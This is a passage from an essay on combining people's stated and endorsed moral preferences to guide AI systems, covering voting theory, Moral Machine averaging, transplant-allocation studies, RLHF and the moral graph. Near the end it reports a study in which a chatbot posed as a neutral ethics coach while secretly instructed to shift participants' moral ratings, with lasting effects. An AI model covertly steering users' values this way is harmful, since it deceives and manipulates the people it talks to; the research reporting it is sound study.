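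*What are human values* (2024) describes a process that relies less on choices. A chatbot interviews participants about their values, and they then say which values they think are wiser in a particular context. The group's answers form a "moral graph", which is meant to be the target for training an AI system. Asking which value is wiser is close to asking for a higher-order preference. The man who favours lighter drinkers could answer that treating patients equally is wiser than rewarding good habits, which his choices alone would not have revealed. But people can be wrong about wisdom too, and Huckleberry Finn would probably have said that respect for property was wiser than his sympathy for Jim.

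## Whether the problems of voting return one level up

A hospital that knows what each stakeholder endorses, and why, still has to combine the answers of people who disagree. Combining moral views might seem easier than combining ordinary preferences, because people have already set aside the selfish or resentful wishes that caused much of the trouble. A system that combines ordinary preferences serves as a comparison.

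### Averaging 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* works in four steps:

1. Visitors to the Moral Machine website judge 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are pregnant women, male athletes or dogs.
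2. From a visitor's answers, the system estimates how much weight she gives to each of the 23 features.
3. It averages everybody's weights into a single set.
4. When a car faces a new dilemma, it scores each option with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

In the second step, the system uses a model in which a visitor's chance of preferring one outcome to another depends on the weighted differences between them, much like the model Keswani and colleagues used with kidney patients. The system does the averaging in advance because a car with failed brakes has only a split second to choose. The researchers want the car to use the result only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

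The researchers prove that a vote would give the same answer as the last step. If the population's preferences have the form of the averaged model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never harms an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The Borda count is one such rule. There are also no cycles, because a single set of weights puts all the options in one order.

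Arrow's theorem causes no trouble here because the third step has already removed the disagreement by using the size of people's weights as well as their rankings. The model assumes that everyone's answers are equally random, so a visitor who answers very consistently gets larger weights and has more influence on the average, though nobody seems to have chosen this as a moral principle.

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count based on the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with a vote among the models. The researchers could not test whether the models match the people on the real data, where visitors made only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with just ten features, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to find the true winner 84.3 per cent of the time.

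### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the averaging step with a simple model of a population split into a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same weights, which form an arrow of length 1. The angle between the two groups' arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree on half of all pairs of options, and groups whose arrows are opposite disagree on all of them.

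Suppose the minority is 30 per cent of the population and the arrows are at right angles. The average goes 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, which puts it 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority's share of the disputes is this angle divided by the angle between the groups:

23.2 / 90 = 25.8 per cent

The same calculation for other angles gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
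|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its 30 per cent, and it loses most when it disagrees most.

Whether this is unfair depends on the standard. If the two groups voted on each pair separately, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging gives a minority more influence than the majority rule in the kidney example does. Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with proportionality, which is not obviously the right standard for moral questions. If a fifth of a hospital's stakeholders wanted to penalise blamed patients, penalising them in a fifth of cases would seem unjust to both sides.

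Their second result is that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence if the groups can choose what to report. In the example with right angles, the majority reports an arrow 25.4 degrees further from the minority's than its true one, and the average then points in exactly the direction the majority truly prefers. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every pure-strategy equilibrium, a situation in which each group reports a single arrow and neither can gain by changing it. If the groups are similar in size and almost opposite in their views, there is no such equilibrium, and at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

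To misreport their preferences strategically, people need to know how large the groups are and where the average is heading. Visitors to the Moral Machine saw only a handful of dilemmas and probably didn't plan to do this, so the figures for honest reporting apply better to them. A hospital that consulted the same organised groups every year would have more reason to worry about misreporting.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows her preferences, is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie. Critics object that it leaves momentous decisions to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. In the kidney example, it would put B first with probability 3/5 on the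 stated rankings and 1/5 on the endorsed ones.

None of this depends on whether the arrows represent stated or endorsed preferences. Using endorsed preferences helps a minority only if it brings the groups closer together. It does for the five kidney stakeholders: comparing every pair of them on every pair of rules gives 18 disagreements in the stated rankings and 14 in the endorsed ones. But endorsed preferences could easily differ more than stated ones. For example, two people who both want their own relatives treated first may hold opposite views about what a hospital owes to strangers.

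### Three people and three rankings

Full hyper-preferences can make the collective decision less clear, even though they contain more information than endorsed rankings.

Suppose another hospital uses the same three rules and has narrowed its choice to three rankings of them: LWB, LBW and BLW. It asks a nurse, a donor and an economist to order these rankings on moral grounds:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
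|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | LWB | BLW | LBW |
| Donor | BLW | LBW | LWB |
| Economist | LBW | LWB | BLW |

The nurse wants blame to rank last but, like the earlier stakeholder who dislikes half-measures, would rather it ranked first than second. The donor wants blame to rank as high as possible. The economist wants it only as a fallback, and would rather it ranked last than first.

The nurse and the economist prefer LWB to BLW. The nurse and the donor prefer BLW to LBW, and the donor and the economist prefer LBW to LWB. Each ranking loses to another by two votes to one, although all three people have given sincere and consistent moral judgements.

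Their first-choice rankings do not form a cycle. If the hospital had asked only for those, it would have found that everyone puts L above W, two people put L above B, and two put B above W. Pairwise majority would have given LBW. The hospital would have had a clear result without knowing that the nurse considers that ranking the worst of the three.

### Arrow's theorem with rankings as the alternatives

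Arrow's theorem applies to any list of more than two alternatives, and the alternatives can themselves be rankings. If a hospital allows every possible hyper-preference, no rule for combining them meets all five of Arrow's conditions.

Weak Pareto, one of the theorem's conditions, is even more attractive at this level. It looked doubtful for stated preferences because everybody might prefer something they all think wrong. That objection disappears when people rank what they want the hospital to act on, so it is harder to justify giving up weak Pareto to escape the theorem.

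The hospital could instead restrict the hyper-preferences it accepts. Three kidney rules can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can be ordered in 720 ways, each a possible hyper-preference. Only 36 of these respect betweenness, the condition that if one ranking agrees with a person's own on every pair that another does, and on at least one more, she must prefer the first. The nurse's hyper-preference violates this condition. Betweenness would require her to put LBW above BLW, and LBW would then beat both of the other rankings being compared.

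The cycle disappears because LBW lies between LWB and BLW. All three people's preferences would then fit the left-to-right pattern that Black showed to be safe. But this also depends on which rankings people endorse. Under betweenness, someone who endorses WBL would put LBW last of the three because it is the exact opposite of her own ranking. She would break the pattern even though her preferences are not eccentric.

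Requiring people's hyper-preferences to respect betweenness does not, in general, avoid Arrow's theorem. The rankings LWB, WBL and BLW are all two swaps apart, and none lies between the other two. A person who endorses one of them may therefore put the other two in either order, which makes all six orders of the three possible. This is enough for Arrow's proof, so any rule that meets his other conditions must let one person dictate the collective order of these three rankings. Requiring people to respect Kemeny distance does not help, because the distances are equal.

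A hospital that needs only a top ranking could use the transitive closure of the majority relation, the rule that passed the test of hyper-stability. In the nurse's case, this rule produces a three-way tie, which the hospital still has to break.

Restricting hyper-preferences also has a moral drawback. If the hospital rejects the nurse's answer for producing a cycle, it ignores part of the moral view it asked her for.

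### Ideal advisors who still disagree

People may disagree about what they endorse only because they are badly informed or partial to themselves, much as Harsanyi thought. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers what follows if this is wrong. He examines "ideal-advisor" theories of what makes moral claims true, which hold that one thing is morally better than another if suitably idealised people would prefer it. Roderick Firth, for example, imagined observers who know all the non-moral facts, can imagine anything, and are disinterested and dispassionate. Adler requires only that the advisors be rational, well informed and impartial, and asks what would be morally better if they still ranked things differently.

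Some of these theorists have tried to avoid the question. Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge. Richard Brandt allowed that they might not, and suggested that "morally wrong" could then mean what the speaker, if fully rational, would want a moral code to prohibit. That might work as a theory of moral language, but it is little help to a hospital that has to set a single queue for many people who might disagree even if fully rational.

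Adler adapts Arrow's framework to the problem. He assumes that the result must match the advisors' view when they all agree, that all advisors count equally, and that the comparison between two options depends only on how the advisors rank those two. Unlike Arrow, he allows rankings with gaps, where two options are not equally good but neither is better.

If the advisors could have any rankings, only one rule would meet these conditions when there are more than two options. Adler calls it the Unanimity Rule. If one advisor prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, the rule leaves the two options incomparable. The rule gives only one verdict for the rankings that the nurse, the donor and the economist put first, which is that L is better than W. It gives no verdict for the endorsed rankings of the five original stakeholders, who had no middle ground either.

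The Unanimity Rule avoids Arrow's impossibility result by leaving options unranked when people disagree about them, but a hospital must still allocate a kidney when its advisors disagree. It would need a second rule for those cases, and it would use that rule for most of its decisions.

If idealisation excludes some combinations of rankings without forcing everyone to agree, more rules become possible, sometimes including majority vote. But Adler also considers a consistency condition, which requires the same pattern of disagreement to produce the same pattern of results whatever the options are. Combined with one more mild condition, this leads back to the Unanimity Rule. His reason for requiring consistency is that, on an ideal-advisor theory, moral facts depend only on the advisors' preferences. A designer need not accept the consistency condition. She can reasonably use majority rule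 for parking permits and require near-unanimity before a hospital penalises anyone.

Adler counts a combination of rankings as possible only if idealised advisors could have it, which depends on what rationality and impartiality require. A designer who wants to exclude some hyper-preferences needs a similar reason, beyond the fact that voting would be easier without them.

He also gives a reason for counting everyone equally, though a hospital may not share it. In his theory, the advisors' preferences make something morally better. If they were only evidence about what is better, some advisors might be more expert than others and deserve more weight. A hospital that collects endorsed rankings to find out which policy is right could give a transplant ethicist's answer more weight, but it should weight all answers equally if it collects them because everyone affected is entitled to a say.

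### Lying about what one endorses

Even people who take morality seriously may vote dishonestly, because a strong moral conviction makes the result matter more to them and can therefore be a reason to lie.

Suppose the second hospital deals with its cycle by voting in two rounds, first between LWB and BLW, and then between the winner and LBW. If everyone votes honestly, LWB wins the first round and LBW wins the second, which the nurse thinks is the worst outcome. If she instead votes in the first round for BLW, which puts blamed patients last, it wins by two votes to one and then beats LBW with her vote and the donor's. Voting dishonestly gets her a better outcome by her own moral standards.

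A cleverer rule would not reliably solve this. As Baum notes, Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, under common conditions, no voting procedure removes the incentive for tactical voting. To vote tactically, the nurse has to predict the other votes, but that is easy on a committee of three.

Asking for endorsed preferences also creates an incentive, absent from ordinary voting, to present selfish preferences as moral ones. If the hospital announces that it will follow only what people morally endorse, a patient who expects to gain many years from a transplant has a reason to say that L is the only fair rule. Under Armstrong's proposal, in which people choose how much weight their moral preferences get, she could label all her preferences as moral. Her choices cannot show that she is insincere, because people often fail to act on rankings they sincerely endorse.

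The hospital could reduce this problem by asking people to judge cases where they have nothing to gain, or by asking them before they know whether they will need a kidney. Both methods make lying less useful, but someone could still exaggerate a view she sincerely holds.

### Manipulating whose values count, and what they are

Tactical voting is a small part of what can go wrong. In his 2024 paper, Seth Baum looks for ways to manipulate a system that follows society's values, much as a security researcher looks for ways to break into a network. He sorts them by the decision they affect and by whether they happen during design or afterwards:

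| Decision | During design | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only one's allies | Kill one's rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Draw district boundaries to suit oneself | – |

Some of these manipulations can happen without a hostile faction. Baum points out that genocide and imported disease greatly reduced the Indigenous population of the Americas, and that Indigenous peoples tend to place more moral value on nature and future generations. A system that gives equal weight to everyone alive today therefore gives less weight to those values than it would have without those deaths. If artificial minds could ever vote, someone could win by making copies of them.

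The design column matters most for hyper-preferences. Baum observes that a system can often be set up in several defensible ways, so a designer can work out what result each would give and choose the setup whose result he prefers. The designer would then have picked "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason".

Recording both stated and endorsed rankings adds another such choice. In the kidney example, a manager could use whichever rankings produce the policy he wants and say he respects either people's words or their moral views. A hospital could guard against this by committing to one kind of ranking before anyone sees the answers.

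Banning every attempt to influence people's values would be a mistake, because teaching ethics and arguing honestly also change what people endorse. A designer therefore has to distinguish good influence from bad, and Baum suggests three possible tests: whether existing social decisions, such as laws, permit the influence, whether it improves the choice of whose views count and how, or whether it is acceptable under some independent moral theory. He argues that the first two are not always enough. In a dictatorship, laws do not come from a social choice. And a system that counts everyone who is alive still does so after someone kills their opponents, so only the third test would rule out the killing.

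One of his proposals is a hybrid system that mainly aims at people's welfare and follows their collective values where doing so does not reduce welfare significantly. This limits the damage a manipulated vote can do, but somebody has to choose the measure of welfare and decide what counts as a significant reduction.

### A rule for choosing the rule

Letting stakeholders make such choices is the obvious way to settle them fairly. In HCVA, for example, stakeholders say which principle should combine their values. If they also voted on how to combine those answers, they would need a rule for that vote.

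Seth Baum credits Mahendra Prasad with naming this difficulty the "democratic imposition problem". A process gets its legitimacy from the people taking part, but somebody has to impose its first rules on them.

We cannot always settle which voting rule to use by looking for one that would win under its own procedure, because more than one rule may do so. Suppose three of five stakeholders want majority rule, while the other two want the hospital to change its policy only if everyone agrees. If they decide by majority vote, majority rule wins three to two. If they start with a unanimity requirement, the two refuse to change it, so the requirement stays.

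Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here, because a vote about voting rules does not gain authority by being about other votes. Such a vote can be informative, but its justification has to come from somewhere else, such as the reasons for the starting rule.

The regress is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because people can correct the first rule later. A hospital could start with majority rule because people understand it, publish its reasons, and let stakeholders change the rule through a published procedure. People with no standing at the start might still wait a long time for a say.

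### Moderating a photograph

Baum and Slavkovik generalize from problems like these. Developers often hope that combining different people's preferences, which the paper also calls choice aggregation, will spare them value aggregation and uncertainty aggregation.

Their example, the program that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", shows how much depends on value aggregation alone. In one version the program marks each option like this:

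| Feature of the photograph | Removing the post | Leaving it up |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | Favourable |
| It is a historical document | Unfavourable | Favourable |

If the program counts favourable marks, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If it uses only the most decisive feature of each option, that might be the lost history for removal and the naked child for leaving the post up. Both options then get an unfavourable mark and tie. The result also depends on the standard of permissibility. If an option needs two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither is permissible.

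The program may also not know who will see the post. Uncertainty aggregation multiplies an option's value in each situation by the probability of that situation and adds up the results. Suppose that leaving the post up has a value of 2 if the readers are adults and −4 if they are children, and that removing it has a value of 0. If p is the probability that the readers are children, the expected value of leaving it up is:

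2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − 6p

The program should leave the post up if p is below 1/3. Baum and Slavkovik apply the same method to uncertainty about which moral view is correct, where the numbers are much harder to defend.

If the company asked the public whether to remove the post, it would still have to decide whether to ask its users, everyone in the country, or Phan Thi Kim Phúc in particular, the person in the photograph. It would also have to choose how to put the question and how to count the answers. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that asking people "merely relocates" the moral choices, often to places where they are harder to see.

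Even the rule that everyone's answer should count equally is a moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik think it often matters who someone is, and give the example of letting the person whose birthday it is choose lunch. They also cite Sen's principle of liberalism, which reserves some decisions for individuals. If someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants her own phone to block it, other users' votes should not override her choice. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can always respect such rights and also meet some other attractive conditions, so a designer may have to decide which to give up.

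The same argument applies to hyper-preferences. Asking people what they endorse moves part of the moral decision from the designer to them, but the designer still decides whom to ask, which rankings to offer and how to combine the answers.

Moving the choice up a level may be less futile than "relocates" suggests, because people who disagree about a question often agree about how to settle it. The donor and the nurse will probably never agree about blame, but they might both accept a vote by the people on the waiting list. Moving the choice achieves less if everyone can predict the result of each procedure, since they will argue about the procedure just as they argued about blame.

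### The case for social choice

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic. They state in the title of a 2024 position paper that social choice "should guide AI alignment in dealing with diverse human feedback". According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Conitzer and other colleagues had already suggested in 2017 that models of several people's moral values could vote on what a machine should do.

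The case starts from the fact that developers who train systems on many people's feedback are already combining it, whether with a rule whose properties they know or with one they have never examined. Baum and Slavkovik cite the 2024 paper for the complaint that alignment work often overlooks what social choice theory has established. They also report its emphasis on properties such as strategy-proofness, equal treatment of participants and independence of clones.

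Independence of clones means that adding a near-copy of an option should not change the result in any important way. Suppose that three of five people prefer L to B and two prefer B to L. With one point for a first place and none for a second, the Borda count gives L three points and B two. Now somebody adds B′, a version of B with slightly different wording, which everyone places just below B:

| | Three people with L, B, B′ | Two people with B, B′, L | Total |
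|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B′ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B now wins, although no one's preferences have changed. This is a serious fault if the options are answers written by a language model, which can produce any number of near-copies. The averaged Moral Machine model avoids this fault because adding an option never changes the order of the others.

Results like this are valuable because they do not require settling the moral question first. The nurse and the donor disagree about blame, but neither has a reason to want a rule that rewards whoever submits the most copies. Baum and Slavkovik agree that strategy-proofness and independence of clones are relatively uncontroversial. They object to the idea that a good aggregation rule could free developers from taking a moral position.

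They seem to be right on that point, since Arrow's theorem shows that a designer has to give up at least one attractive property but does not show which one. Which property to give up may also differ from case to case. A voting rule for hyper-preferences could allow cycles if stakeholders can meet again to resolve them, but a car with failed brakes needs a rule that always returns an answer.

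## Endorsed values in the specification of AI systems

Before applying any voting rule, a developer has to decide what to ask people and how to turn their answers into something a system can follow. Some of the most detailed attempts to do this concern organ transplants, where the decision is narrow and a short list of facts describes each patient. The task is harder for general-purpose language models, because nobody can list in advance the situations in which they will be used.

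### Correcting people's judgements about kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a donor had died. He had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to build a program that could tell such a surgeon what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial.

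Their plan has five steps:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Remove duplicates and vague wording, add facts that ethicists consider relevant, and check the new list with other people.
3. Show participants pairs of patients in which the facts conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants may also flip a coin.
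4. Train a model to predict each participant's choices from the listed facts.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

Steps 1 and 3 are separate because people seem better at saying which facts matter than at saying how much each should count.

The corrections in step 5 rely on further experiments. Researchers would measure ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their choices change. They would measure confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine facts and looking for facts that strongly affect choices only in the longest descriptions. They would reduce bias by hiding facts such as race, then check whether the model still gives black patients fewer kidneys than otherwise similar white patients, since a postal code can stand in for race.

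Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they have not tested all of this, and that confusion may be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. Having five children might count in a patient's favour in a short description, but not in a longer one that also mentions a conviction for child abuse. Correcting for confusion could then remove a sensible judgement.

The result is mainly an informed preference, with partiality removed. US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued similarly in 1976 that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. The proposal also involves endorsement, because people say in step 1 which facts ought not to count. If a participant says that drinking should not matter but keeps picking the lighter drinker, a hospital could remove drinking from his model and explain the change by citing his own answer.

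Early survey results give some reason to doubt that endorsed preferences will be kinder than stated ones. The vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney, but most said that smoking, drinking and drug use should, even if the patient stopped before the diagnosis. If this holds more widely, many people may endorse something like rule B, which puts patients last when others blame them for their illness. Some participants may have been thinking about the chance that the transplant would fail, and the researchers still want to find out whether people care that a patient's habits caused the disease.

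A finished model could compare pairs of patients that no participant had seen, but a fact missing from the list would have no effect on its answer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would use it only as a second opinion. If a program trained on hundreds of a surgeon's own judgements gave a different answer from his at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to stop and think, or to call a colleague. Using the program this way is also less paternalistic, because he can ignore it.

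### How language models choose between patients

Instead of running the surveys, a hospital could ask a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' answers with those people had given to the same questions in earlier studies. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

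| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Patients differ only in age or drinking | Mostly chose the younger patient or lighter drinker | Mostly did the same |
| Patients differ only in number of dependants | Mostly chose the patient with more | Varied; Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer |
| Answers outside the majority choice | 17.3% | 0.2% to 6.2% |
| One patient is better in every respect | Over 90% agreement in most cases | Matched people closely |
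| A coin flip is available | Used it regularly | Rarely used it |

The models differed most from people when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In the most controversial cases, most models repeatedly chose the patient whom most people had turned down. Compared with people, the models gave relatively more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and less to time on the waiting list. In the kidney example, that would make the models more likely to choose L and people more likely to choose W.

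Dickerson and colleagues reduced the gap by further training four smaller models on the choices of 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs of patients, and the models were trained on 30 of these. The best model predicted 76.7 per cent of the remaining choices, up from 58 per cent before training. A simple decision tree trained only on these choices reached 77.6 per cent. No method could get close to 100 per cent, given how often people change their own answers. The trained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

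All of these figures measure agreement with stated preferences, so a hospital could not treat a high score as evidence that anyone endorses the model's choices.

Dickerson and colleagues also object that models that nearly always give the same answer hide reasonable disagreement. They suggest training models to reproduce the spread of human answers, not just the most common one. This would be useful in a program that describes public opinion, but less useful in one that recommends one patient over another, because two identical pairs of patients could then get opposite recommendations by chance. The program could instead report, for example, that 70 per cent of people would choose patient A, and leave the decision to a rule the hospital has published.

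### Asking what a transplant system should achieve

Both projects ask people to choose between patients. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) think this confuses means with ends. In their view, people care about what a transplant system achieves, and a computer is better than people at working out which choice of patients will achieve it.

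Their participants therefore compared results for the whole United States. In one question, the second option meant 692 fewer waiting-list deaths each year than the first, but 55 fewer transplants for people from deprived areas. Participants could choose either option or say it was too close to call.

The method assumes that people judge each option by a weighted sum of its results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

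Here x₁ to x₆ are the six results, rescaled so that 0 is worst and 1 is best, and the weights add up to 1. Each answer rules out some weights. With only two results, suppose that one option scores 0.4 and 0.8 and another scores 0.7 and 0.6. Someone who prefers the second option must give the first result a weight of at least 0.4, since 0.3w₁ has to be at least 0.2w₂. The next question can test the middle of the remaining range. With six results, the program first uses such questions to narrow the possible weights quickly, then compares the remaining candidates until it is close enough to an answer.

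Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the survey. They needed about 40 questions on average, and between 17 and 74. The researchers then averaged their weights, trained a policy to maximise the resulting score, and tested it in a simulation that used real transplant records from April to December 2019:

| Result | Average weight | Current US policy | Most life years first | Policy trained on the weights |
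|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from deprived areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
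| Share of the best possible score | – | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The 95 per cent score is impressive because the best possible score comes from a program that knows in advance which donors and patients will appear. But a rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years already reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on asking people about their values. The elicited weights mainly made the policy fairer, by raising transplant rates for patients from deprived areas and hard-to-match patients.

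The weights are also less certain than they appear in the policy. Zilberstein and colleagues tested them by asking each participant ten more questions. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent without the cases that participants found too close to call. Participants disagreed widely about how much weight to give patients who are hard to match, with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Averaging hides that disagreement, and the sample was too small and too academic to represent patients or the public.

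Asking about results helps a hospital worried about resentment, because none of the six results concerns blame, so a participant who wants drinkers to go last cannot say so. This works like the moral filters that some other researchers apply to preferences, except that the filtering happened when the researchers drew up the list of results with clinical experts.

The same feature leaves out a moral objection many people would have. The formula would give two policies the same score if they produced the same six results, even if one of them put blamed patients last. The first stakeholder in the kidney example objects to rule B because of how it treats those patients, whatever the totals are. The hospital could add the transplant rate for blamed patients as a seventh result, but it would have to know about her objection first.

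The weights can apply in some unfamiliar situations. If the supply of hearts doubled, the same weights could score any new policy whose six results a simulator could predict, but they would not cover a new kind of harm or benefit.

### From ratings to written principles

A developer cannot list six results that cover everything a general-purpose language model does, so the most common approach is to train the model on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people, usually paid, compare two or more answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict their judgements as a score, and the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation uses the comparisons without this second model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* classes such comparisons as stated preferences. A rater who picks the more flattering answer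 may believe that models should not flatter people, but the training data contain only her choice. When users ask something new, the trained model extends patterns from the ratings, and nobody can easily tell which moral view it is extending.

Some developers also write principles down. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which a language model uses a short list of principles to produce the comparisons for training. In a collective version, members of the public propose statements and vote on them, and the ones with the broadest support go on the list. One such statement was that the AI "should always do the right thing", which leaves the model to interpret what that means.

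*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) groups constitutional AI with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Both express values as ordinary text, without a theory of what a value is or how one value supports another. Edelman and colleagues think this is why developers keep having to patch vague principles that fail in new contexts. For example, a rule against slurs can lead a moderation system to ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur.

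Written principles have an advantage over ratings because people can read and criticise them before a developer uses them. But publishing a document does not show that the public endorses it. To claim public endorsement, a developer would have to ask people about the principles, and preferably about cases in which the principles conflict.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to collect values that are more specific than slogans. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice and considers part of living well, not just a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may check whether it is open, which is only a means to an end, and whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation, which reflects a value.

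Their process works as follows:

1. A participant picks one of three requests that a user might send to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework. The third asks about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If she replies with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices she has made herself. It then writes up her value on a card, which she can edit.
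3. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in them became wiser.
4. If most of those who answer say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with a context, such as advising someone in distress.
5. An algorithm called PageRank finds the highest-ranking values in each context. A value does well if arrows lead to it from other values that do well.

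Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The typical participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, which the researchers left out when they ranked the values. Participants seemed to like the process, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented. After seeing one value that others considered wiser than their own and one that others considered less wise, 89 per cent thought their own value's position was fair.

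The graph can also give experienced people more influence without anyone choosing experts. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but would have fallen slightly if the researchers had counted only direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value in one context, and someone who opposes abortion might not accept these women as the experts.

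### How near the graph comes to a hyper-preference

The moral graph comes closer to a hyper-preference than ratings do, because participants judge the values people use to make choices. It also avoids the main fault of induced hyper-preferences, which always rank a person's own ranking first. A participant can submit one value and then agree that someone who replaced it with another became wiser.

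The graph still contains much less information than a set of hyper-preferences would. Participants compare individual values, not whole rankings, so a hospital might learn that equal treatment is wiser than blame without learning whether to use LWB or WLB. Each arrow also represents a majority, so the graph does not show any one participant's full ranking of values. The 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and the arrows cover at most 100 of them. A graph with so few comparisons has few chances to contain a cycle, so the lack of cycles is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

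Asking whether a person became wiser is also different from asking what a machine should do. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that participants say which values they themselves would use, and that the best values for a human therapist may not be the best for an AI system in the same position.

A more serious concern is that the way the stories are written may sway participants. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each one so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Suppose the first stakeholder in the kidney example reads about a doctor who used to ask whose fault an illness was and learned to ask what each patient needed. She would probably say that he became wiser, but a well-written story about a doctor who learned to hold people responsible might also persuade her. Showing some participants each story with the change reversed would reveal how much of the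 agreement comes from the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the result, and suggest using participants' own stories in future.

Chatbots can influence people's moral judgements. For the experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while it discussed an immoral event with a participant for up to five minutes. They also secretly instructed it to push ratings below 5, on a scale from 1 to 9, upwards and ratings above 5 downwards. These conversations changed participants' moral values, and the changes lasted. The moral graph's interviewer was instead instructed to draw out values that participants already held, but those participants would have had no easy way to tell the difference.

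For new situations, a language model is meant to describe the context, find the most similar one in the graph and use the highest-ranking value there. The researchers demonstrated this by prompting GPT-4 with values from the graph during a conversation about a child who did not want to take his medication, a subject none of the three original requests covered. They also found that participants were about as likely to approve of a value from a different request (38.3 per cent) as of one from their own (38.2 per cent). This may mean that the values carry over well to new situations. It may also mean that they are too general to distinguish between situations, or that showing people only values similar to their own raised approval.

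In 2024 nobody had trained a model on the graph, though Klingefjord and colleagues were working on it. A year later, all three contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, which describes this family of methods as "still mostly theoretical".

### Principles that people can accept as fair

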